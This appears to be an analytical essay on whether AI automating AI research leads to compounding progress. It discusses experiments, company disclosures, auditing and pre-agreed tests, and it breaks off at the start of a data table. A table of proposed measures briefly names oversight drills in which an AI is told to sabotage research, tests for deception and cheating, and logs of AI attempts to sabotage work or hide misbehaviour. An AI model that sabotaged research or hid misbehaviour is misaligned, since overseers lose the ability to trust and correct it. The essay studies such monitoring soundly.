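A commenter on the takeoff post argued that most of this evidence would be uninformative. On this view, a software-only takeoff depends on some mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI can. It might be the ability to reach good designs with far fewer experiments, or to develop a thousand years' worth of new theory in a short time. Studying research led by people would therefore be little help in predicting what happens once AI starts to increase that ability. The commenter compared it to predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread by measuring how long it took to appear.

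The author agrees that AI research late in a takeoff may look nothing like human research. But early in a takeoff, AI systems may work much like a very large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If the returns to that kind of labour are too low, progress is less likely to start compounding. The author also expects to learn from AI systems as they take over more of the research.

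The commenter replied that ordinary returns would be too slow to matter. Without the special ability, companies would have time to build far more hardware before software alone produced superintelligence. And if one generation of AI failed to start a takeoff, the next might still succeed.

Each time AI reaches a new level of capability and progress doesn't start compounding, that is weak evidence against compounding progress. Suppose someone gives compounding progress a 60% chance and thinks it is equally likely to begin at any of five successive levels. If it doesn't begin at the first level, the probability falls to 55%. After three failures it is 38%, and after four it is 23%. Together the failures are substantial evidence, provided the person said in advance which levels they had in mind. Otherwise they could always add another level and never be shown to be wrong.

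The objection is much stronger against some events than others. Evidence about how quickly people find new ideas could easily stop applying once AI does the research differently. But if software progress slows after compute levels off, even though AI already does most of the research, that is direct evidence about the returns to AI's own research. It would also help to measure the abilities the commenter mentioned, such as how many experiments an AI system needs to reach a finding compared with skilled people. If that number fell quickly from one model to the next, observers would have some warning that results from human-led research would soon be a poor guide to AI-led research.

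## Which experiments could separate research labour from computing power?

An experimenter can change research labour while holding computing power fixed, or the reverse, whereas historical data rarely show one changing without the other. Existing trials of coding assistants measure how quickly programmers finish tasks, but finishing tasks faster does not necessarily speed up AI progress. Ho and Whitfill found that r could plausibly be above or below 1. They think that further analysis of historical data would add little and that experiments are now the best way to learn more, and they suggest three.

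### What Ho and Whitfill propose

One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each improves AI software. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made almost as much progress, compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

An experiment has to assign compute budgets at random. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, found that runs using more of their compute budget scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs, with the agent and model held fixed). But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so success could cause the higher compute use. Company records have the same problem if the most promising projects get the most chips.

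Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Earlier studies inferred this from published papers, where nobody controlled which data each model used. An experimenter could train an older and a newer model design, each on both older and newer data. If the newer data alone cut the compute needed fivefold and the newer design alone cut it twofold, data would account for most of the gain. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could make them think a software explosion is less likely. The experimenter would also need to record whether people or AI systems produced the newer data.

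The remaining proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill admit that a proper test needs a training run as large as those at the leading companies, which few organisations can afford. They also warn that researchers could still put good experimental data into a bad model of how research works, and they doubt that experiments will settle the question.

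One reader of their article doubted that existing machine learning research had left out anything they would want to know. That seems too pessimistic, at least about the first proposal, because researchers often compare methods but seldom randomly assign one another budgets. The reader would rather study what stops AI from doing research, such as its need for so much data or its difficulty in learning on the job. This would help predict when AI could take over the work, but progress might still slow afterwards.

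### Can small experiments find large improvements?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, describes tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team trained a scaled-down version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and added well-known improvements to it. For each improvement, they estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it.

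Even in this small model, three changes together had the same effect as about 3.5 times as much compute: layer normalisation, a better way of representing word order, and a faster way of calculating attention. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a stable size, and attention is the operation that relates words to one another. A fourth change, multi-query attention, made no difference to training.

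The team also reviewed the history of several families of language models, from which Josephson concludes that the largest advances, above all the transformer, help little at small scale but are equivalent to a 10- to 50-fold or greater increase in compute at large scale. He estimates that such "compute-dependent" advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If so, a company with few chips would struggle to find the most important improvements.

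A reader replied to Josephson that the experiments do not support this conclusion. The team tested only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention. Its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run, but the team did not measure the cost of running one. The reader added that researchers first found the transformer and the other two main examples with training runs equivalent to about an hour on one H100 chip. Today's largest runs use about ten million times as much compute.

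This objection is convincing, because a small experiment can find an improvement whose value differs between the two scales, as long as researchers can predict how that value will grow. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Another reader brought up GPT-4.5, which disappointed people, whatever small experiments came before it.

A third reader made a better argument for a compute bottleneck. If most improvements help more at larger scale, past software progress depended partly on training runs getting bigger, and the same discoveries would yield less with compute fixed. In Ho's comparison, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which fits this argument.

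A more useful version of the study would train models with each new method at several scales. Before each larger run, researchers would use the results of the smaller runs to forecast the method's gain. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that small experiments can replace many large ones.

The reader who criticised the tests also predicted that a fivefold cut in compute would slow software progress by a factor of about 2 with a fixed human staff. If AI did all the research, the factor would be about 3.5, because the AI researchers need chips too. Randomly assigning compute budgets could test this prediction.

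### How much computing power can good judgement save?

An expert who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so better research labour might make up for missing compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this skill experimental taste, and in *TasteVal* they measured it on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

In each attempt, the AI model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote all the experiment code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same programming agent and computing limit but had no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

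Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is equivalent to matching the expert's result from 40 hours of chip time in about 17 hours. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

This is good evidence that better labour can replace some experimental compute. It also weakens a common argument for the input-driven view, because using compute well becomes more valuable as research depends more on compute. Making each chip-hour 2.3 times as productive would raise research output about 1.7-fold if compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, but only 1.4-fold with Greenblatt's weight of 0.4. A real company would probably gain less, since its researchers already use AI.

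The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But in the same attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores relative to the experts, which have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Neither trend shows how much AI contributed to improving the newer models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more labour helps when experimental compute stays fixed. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, which multiplied its efficiency by 1.38 and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency multiplier runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

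The tasks differ from research at leading companies in several ways:

- Each needs only one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.
- The models did not choose which problems to study. Anthropic built a test of a related skill, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers about which proposal is better only 77% of the time, so this kind of judgement is hard to score.
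- None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. But neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may simply not require one.

### Varying labour and compute separately

TasteVal mostly compares researchers of different quality. To measure how labour and compute work together, an experimenter could assign tasks at random to four kinds of team: a baseline team, one with ten times the labour, one with ten times the experimental compute, and one with ten times both.

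In the simplest model, research output is labour^a × compute^(1 − a). The exponent a is 0.6 with Greenblatt's weights and about one third with Ho and Whitfill's. If labour and compute are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, a constant-elasticity formula like the one Whitfill and Wu use is more suitable:

output = (⅓ × labour^ρ + ⅔ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

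Ten times the labour then gives (0.0033 + 0.6667)^(−½), or about 1.2 times the output. Even unlimited labour would give hardly more than that.

| Team | Output if labour's exponent is 0.6 | Output if it is one third | Output if the two are strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times the labour | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times the compute | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

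Comparing only the first two teams could be badly misleading. Suppose ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.2. This result fits the middle column, where further labour would keep raising output without limit. It also fits the complements formula if labour has a weight of 0.79 instead of one third, but then output is already almost at its ceiling. Results from the team with extra compute would distinguish the two cases, because its output would be 4.6 times the baseline in the first and only 1.1 times in the second.

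The experimenter can also multiply the gain from labour alone by the gain from compute alone and compare the product with the gain from increasing both. The product equals the combined gain of 10 in the first two columns but is only 2.1 in the last, which shows the bottleneck. If labour and compute could easily replace each other, the product would exceed the combined gain. This check works even if large teams get in each other's way and the combined gain is well below 10.

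Using AIs as the researchers would make this experiment much easier, because an experimenter can run as many copies as the design requires or change how long each one thinks. The computing power that runs the AIs should count as labour, separately from the computing power that runs their experiments. TasteVal does this by leaving the models' own thinking out of the compute budget.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source research environment that could be adapted to separate labour from compute. In it, AI agents try to improve another AI system within a fixed budget. Doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the results for three of four combinations of agent and test. But the budget pays for both training runs and help from other AI models, so this comparison changes labour and compute together.

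Agents may also be unable to use a larger budget. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, as they lost track of their work and repeated similar experiments. With such agents, extra compute would look useless even if a good researcher could use it very well. Newer models seem better at using long runs. In TasteVal, 43% of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 were still producing improvements after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

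### How precise would the results have to be?

The pace of progress corresponds to the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so large differences in output can look small in a short trial. If the baseline team made a model 10% more efficient, the team with ten times the labour would achieve gains of 46%, 23% or 12% under the three columns. A test with a low maximum score could hide these differences completely, because all the teams would score near the maximum.

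TasteVal gives a rough idea of how noisy such an experiment would be. Its comparison of longer and shorter thinking used six tasks. With the same noise, about nine tasks would give an 80% chance of telling apart any two of the labour effects in the table.

A milder bottleneck is much harder to detect. In Forethought's example, where unlimited labour could speed up progress about 30-fold, a tenfold increase in either labour or compute alone raises output 2.8-fold. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 7.7, not far below the tenfold gain from increasing both together. Detecting that difference would take nearly 80 tasks.

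Changing the inputs by a factor of 100 would be more efficient. Each input alone would then raise output sixfold, and these separate gains multiply to 36, while changing both together would raise output 100-fold. Six tasks would be enough to detect this difference if the noise stayed the same. At TasteVal's prices, running each task six times for every kind of team would cost roughly $2 million.

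But using one chip for 4,000 hours would take over five months, so the teams with extra compute would need many chips at once. That changes the experiment, because extra chips let researchers try more things in each round but don't give them more rounds of results to learn from, as a longer run would. 4,000 chip-hours is also tiny compared with the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model alone, so the experiment would miss any bottleneck that appears only close to that size.

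### Why a short trial cannot show compounding

Even a perfect two-by-two experiment would measure only part of the feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that the loop's strength depends on every link, including the link from better algorithms to more capable AI and the link from more capable AI to faster discoveries. It also depends on whether each discovery makes the next one harder.

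Suppose the experiment finds that labour's exponent is 0.6, and that each 1% improvement in software provides 1% more AI labour, so the loop through labour has a strength of 0.6. Whitfill and Wu's model adds a second number for how existing software affects the discovery of new improvements. If that number is 0.5, the sum is 1.1 and progress compounds, but if it is 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows down. The two-by-two experiment would give the same results in both cases.

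A trial lasting a few months could not measure the second number directly either. Suppose two fully automated laboratories both start by improving software threefold a year, one with an r of 1.2 and the other with an r of 0.8. After three months, the first would be progressing about 5% faster than at the start and the second about 7% slower. TasteVal's uncertainty about a single model is many times larger than either change. The difference would be obvious only after their software had improved 27-fold, which would take roughly three years. The first laboratory would then be progressing 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and the second less than half as fast.

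Other measurements could supply the missing links. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They put the current figure at about 9%, though it seems to be rising. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI did all the research, adding experimental taste would be enough to pass the threshold under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, adding taste would be enough under at most half of those assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that taste improves as quickly in a company's large projects as it does on single-chip tasks, which nobody has tested.

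A more direct experiment would run for several rounds. In one group, the AI system produced in each round would do the next round's research. In the other, the original system would do all the research. Both groups would have the same amount of compute for experiments. If later improvements came faster in the first group, and the gap kept widening, the inherited improvements would be speeding up research. To show compounding, the first group would also have to speed up compared with its own earlier rounds. Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the systems their agents improve are better at later research.

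### Could Anthropic's 14-day wait serve as a test?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, but its purpose is safety. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short.

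Researchers could still study the two-week wait. During that time, the company has a model that is better at AI research but doesn't use it for that work, while its staff and older models carry on. If AI labour drives progress, software should improve faster once the wait ends.

The change would probably be too small to see. Suppose the new model makes researchers 20% more productive than the old one did. If software improves threefold a year, it improves by about 4.3% in two weeks. With the new model, it would improve by 4.6% under Ho and Whitfill's weights and 4.8% under Greenblatt's.

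Other things change at the same time. The end of a large training run can free chips for experiments just as the wait begins. Staff might also save work for the new model, which would make output jump on day 15 without changing the total.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasts that if the wait applied throughout AI's rise to superhuman ability, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland forecasts that Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Someone who holds the input-driven view should expect shorter delays. But nobody will be able to check either forecast, because there will be no comparison with an Anthropic that developed the same models without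 waiting.

To create a fair comparison without shortening anyone's wait, Anthropic could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams after day 14 and make the others wait at least two more weeks. Repeating this for several models would reduce the noise, and a longer extra wait would give the difference more time to appear. But teams share code and ideas, so those still waiting would also benefit from the new model, and the comparison would underestimate its effect.

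## What would AI companies have to measure and disclose?

AI companies already hold most of the data that could distinguish between the two views, because they must track their own chips, staff and models. Outsiders see little of it. According to CSET's workshop report, evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

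### Fourteen things a company could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Some track how much AI research is done by AI, others track the pace of AI progress, and others track how well people understand and control the research.

The last column of the table gives a rough, invented likelihood ratio for compounding progress against a one-time speed-up, assuming the measure rises a lot for the second year in a row. For compute efficiency, this means the yearly gain itself grows again.

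| Measure | How a company would collect it | What it tracks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Give AI tests such as replicating a paper | Automation, pace | 1.2 |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared | Run randomised trials on the same tasks | Automation, pace, oversight | 1.3 |
| Oversight drills | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a sandbox and count how often safeguards catch it | Oversight | 1 |
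| Misaligned behaviour in tests | Test for cheating, sabotage and deception | Oversight | 1 |
| Compute efficiency | Calculate how much less compute reaches a fixed score each year | Automation, pace | 4 |
| Staff views | Survey researchers about the time AI saves on each kind of task | Automation, pace, oversight | 1.2 |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Attach a short survey to sign-offs for training runs and releases | Automation, oversight | 1.3 |
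| Researchers' time | Use software to classify the activity on their screens | Automation, oversight | 1.2 |
| Defects in AI's work | Check random samples of code and analyses | Oversight | 1 |
| Subversion incidents | Log real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Oversight | 1 |
| Headcount and performance | Compile staff records | Automation, pace, oversight | 1 |
| Division of compute | Classify the jobs that run on the company's chips | Automation | 1.3 |
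| Compute's share of research spending | Calculate it from the accounts | Automation | 1.1 |
| AI permissions | List what AI may do without human approval | Automation, oversight | 1.1 |

Measures that only track oversight matter for safety, because an AI system that sabotages experiments is a serious problem whether or not progress compounds. But they have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they provide almost no evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating itself.

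Most of the automation measures are only slightly better, because AI has to do more of the research under either hypothesis. Some can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose compute makes up 67% of a company's research spending and the price of compute rises by 30%, as it did in early 2026. If the company buys the same amount, compute's share rises to 73% with no change in automation. Headcount is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that it could fall because a few people with AI can do the work, or rise because human labour becomes more valuable until AI can do all of the work.

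AI's role in high-stakes decisions is more interesting, because Lambert and others expect human judgement about research to remain a bottleneck. If AI began choosing which training runs to launch, that bottleneck might be disappearing, but the survey would not show whether AI chose well.

Compute efficiency is the only measure that directly tracks software progress. It would be much more useful if companies also disclosed how they divide their compute, because outsiders need both sets of data to tell whether software progress sped up or stayed fast while experimental compute was flat. In the earlier example of experimental compute levelling off, continued fast progress had a likelihood ratio of about 8.

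Collecting the compute data should not be very difficult. Companies reserve hardware months in advance and track its use closely, so they would mainly need to sort jobs into consistent categories. The main obstacle is secrecy, since rivals could learn from the figures how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their main training runs in 2024.

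### What Anthropic publishes about automation

Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level.

These numbers are a poor guide to research output. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the guess may be too low now, but the objection still applies. METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose about twofold, compared with a 45-fold rise in code.

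The two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If people still wrote 10% of the code, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much code by hand as an engineer contributed in total in 2024. If engineers write no more by hand than that 2024 total, Claude's share must be at least 98%. "Over 90%" may mean 98%, or the two figures may count different things. Either way, the share has little room left to rise. The Decoder had already reported a figure of over 90% in its coverage of *When AI builds itself*.

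Anthropic's other well-known figure is that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It comes from a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how AI agents are overseen and how compute is allocated.

An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI R&D work. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

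The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The result depends on which tasks are counted. Redwood Research has argued that the fraction of work done by AI is a weak measure, because people do different work once AI makes some of it easy. For example, a team might have 100 tasks a week, all led by people. If Claude makes small data analyses so easy that the team asks it for 35 extra ones, Claude then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original work. Weighting tasks by their value would help, but someone would have to judge that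 value.

Another weakness is that one Claude model rated the work of others. The February figure is some evidence against frequent errors, because a grader that often mistook human-led work for AI-led work would have produced a number well above 1%. By August, though, Claude collaborated on most tasks, so many more of them were close to the boundary between collaborating and leading. If 70% of the tasks were collaborative and the grader wrongly rated a tenth of those as AI-led, the errors would account for seven of the 26 percentage points.

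Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by asking people to rate 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing how Claude rated them. The margin of sampling error would be about four percentage points. Anthropic would also need to use the same version of Claude to rate every month's tasks, since a newer version might apply the scale differently.

### Why automation can rise while the pace stays the same

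Even an accurate 26% would hardly help decide between the two views. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research labour every year just to maintain its pace, and AI may supply the extra labour.

Suppose a given amount of progress takes twice as much labour each year, while the human workforce grows by half.

| Year | Labour needed for a steady pace | Human labour | AI labour | AI's share |
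|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 2 | 400 | 225 | 175 | 44% |
| 3 | 800 | 338 | 462 | 58% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 506 | 1,094 | 68% |

AI's share of the research rises from zero to two thirds, but progress never speeds up. Progress would have slowed without AI, so AI does contribute, but an observer who saw only the last column might think progress was accelerating.

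These measures could also miss a speedup. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate nearly everything while one human task still holds back the pace. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures. If AI does its share of the original work almost instantly, raising that share from 0% to 26% makes research at most 1.35 times as fast, while raising it from 95% to 99% can make research five times as fast as it was at 95%.

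*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies similar reasoning to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If better software caused the doubling, software progress must have sped up two- to threefold, since training compute also contributes to capability. If labour and experimental compute are equally important for software progress, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses that the increase must now be about tenfold, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold.

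Cotra concludes that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace. How quickly it has to grow depends on the disputed weights. Suppose AI has just doubled the pace of software progress, and compute and human staff keep growing at their usual rates. To hold the new pace for a year, AI would have to multiply research labour by a further factor of 4 with Greenblatt's figures, or 33 with Ho and Whitfill's. If AI's help stopped growing, the pace would fall to 1.2 to 1.3 times its old level within a year.

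So a company could learn something by publishing both AI's effect on labour and the pace of software progress together. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI in March and about a twelvefold gain by the autumn. The two figures come from different kinds of survey, but taken at face value they imply that the gain grows roughly sixfold a year. If that growth rate continued, the pace of software progress would settle at about 1.5 times its old level with Ho and Whitfill's figures and 2.3 times with Greenblatt's. For progress to keep accelerating, the growth rate of AI's help would have to rise.

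This comparison requires much better surveys. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Asking the same people the same questions every quarter would at least make the trend more reliable.

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

OpenAI has started to publish something closer to a measure of the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their progress and agree on safety standards.

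Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once that loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

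Loss has some advantages over the usual benchmarks because it does not depend on anyone's judgement and a company can track it for years without running out of hard questions. But a bigger training run also lowers the loss, so falling loss alone can't separate better software from more compute. A company would also have to publish the compute used to reach each loss, which would show how much less it needed each year to reach the same loss. This matters because greater compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

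Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it is incomplete and easy to game as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

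Training after pretraining may account for about half of recent progress, at least among models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, AI could be speeding up reinforcement learning a great deal without this showing in the loss curve.

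A company that had agreed to a limit on loss could game the measure in several ways. It could put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might be more dangerous. It could also train on text that resembles the test, which would lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else.

Each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the results or compare them across companies. The lack of comparability is less of a problem for the dispute about self-acceleration, which depends on the trend within one company. But the company would have to keep the test code the same, because adding new code written by AI might make the text easier for AI to predict.

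### Reasons to report high or low

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's contribution and to play it down. Strong results can help them attract customers, investors and staff, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

Anthropic has had both incentives in 2026, when it sold shares to the public while calling for AI development to slow down. It also has a policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

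Small choices matter with a threshold like this. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below two, but METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

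Converting staff productivity into a pace of progress leaves even more room for choice. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that fivefold would be enough. If the pace rises as a fixed power of labour, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast with Anthropic's conversion and 1.8 times as fast with Redwood Research's. Companies should therefore publish the survey results separately from the conversion, so that readers can apply their own conversion.

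An estimate with a range also gives more information than a statement that the speed-up is above or below a threshold. Suppose a cautious company has a 90% chance of reporting a speed-up below 2 if the true figure is 1.6, and a 60% chance if it is 2.2. That report would favour 1.6 over 2.2 by a factor of only 1.5.

Leaving out unreleased models can change the apparent trend. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Dated test scores for internal models are among the most useful things a company could release to help distinguish a jump from a continuing acceleration.

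METR had much more access than that. Over 11 weeks, its staff saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that the staff also held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is close to the central question, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it means sceptics can't examine the evidence behind METR's conclusion. They can still give the conclusion some weight, because METR was allowed to disclose any effect the redactions had on its findings and, according to Mowshowitz,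 its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### What auditors would need to see

Outside auditors could check such evidence without publishing it. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

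These audits may miss the most useful data. An audit of internal controls typically checks whether safeguards exist and work as the company describes. It might well cover AI permissions, incident logs and oversight drills, but the evidence from these is about equally likely whether or not AI progress is accelerating itself. It would cover experimental compute and software efficiency only if the standards required it.

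The disclosures that existing laws require would not show how research output changes with labour and compute. Chan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and that California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Anthropic's own plan looks more promising. The company intends to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, the measures in its September post, including how research compute is divided between safety and other work. Safety received about 6% of that compute in a sample week in July. To decide between the two views, the evaluators would also need to know how much compute went to experiments, to running AI systems that do research,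 and to serving customers.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive data confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but hide useful differences between them. If one company gained experimental compute while another gained mostly AI labour, comparing their progress could help separate the effects of the two inputs. The industry total would show only that both inputs had grown.

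A better compromise might be for each company to publish growth rates without absolute amounts. It could set experimental compute, research labour and software efficiency at 100 in the first quarter and report how each changed, and an auditor could confirm the figures. Ho and Whitfill's formula for r uses only these growth rates and the weights for compute and labour. Rivals would learn how fast a company was growing but not how many chips it owned.

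Even growth rates could help a competitor, so no company has much reason to disclose them first. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem and suggest that companies agree on common measurements or share information through a government-organised arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve within two weeks of each other, so at least some companies will disclose sensitive data when a rival does.

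## How should the two sides write their agreement before the evidence arrives?

Even if AI companies published all the data outsiders need, the two sides could still argue about what a result meant. Since the 1980s, psychologists, and later neuroscientists, have tried to prevent such arguments through adversarial collaboration, with mixed success.

### Why sincere agreements fail

The main difficulty is that people can explain almost any result once they know it. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments, and Treisman agreed that the results he expected would contradict her theory. When he got those results, she came up with a plausible explanation within minutes of why they fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested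 his theory and correctly predicted the results. Kahneman calls this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit".

He thinks it happens because people usually reason forwards from a theory. To get from their own theory to a result it doesn't predict, they would have to think of an extra assumption, and it is easier to concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to the assumption. So opponents can be sincere both when they accept a test and when they later reject it.

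Kahneman's hardest collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work. They disagreed about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and concerned about social justice. When researchers ask one group how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and another group how many are bank tellers and active feminists, the second group often gives the higher number, even though feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. Kahneman thought this happened because Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as including anyone who is either.

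Hertwig proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, whom both men trusted, acted as arbiter and collected the data. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report these average estimates:

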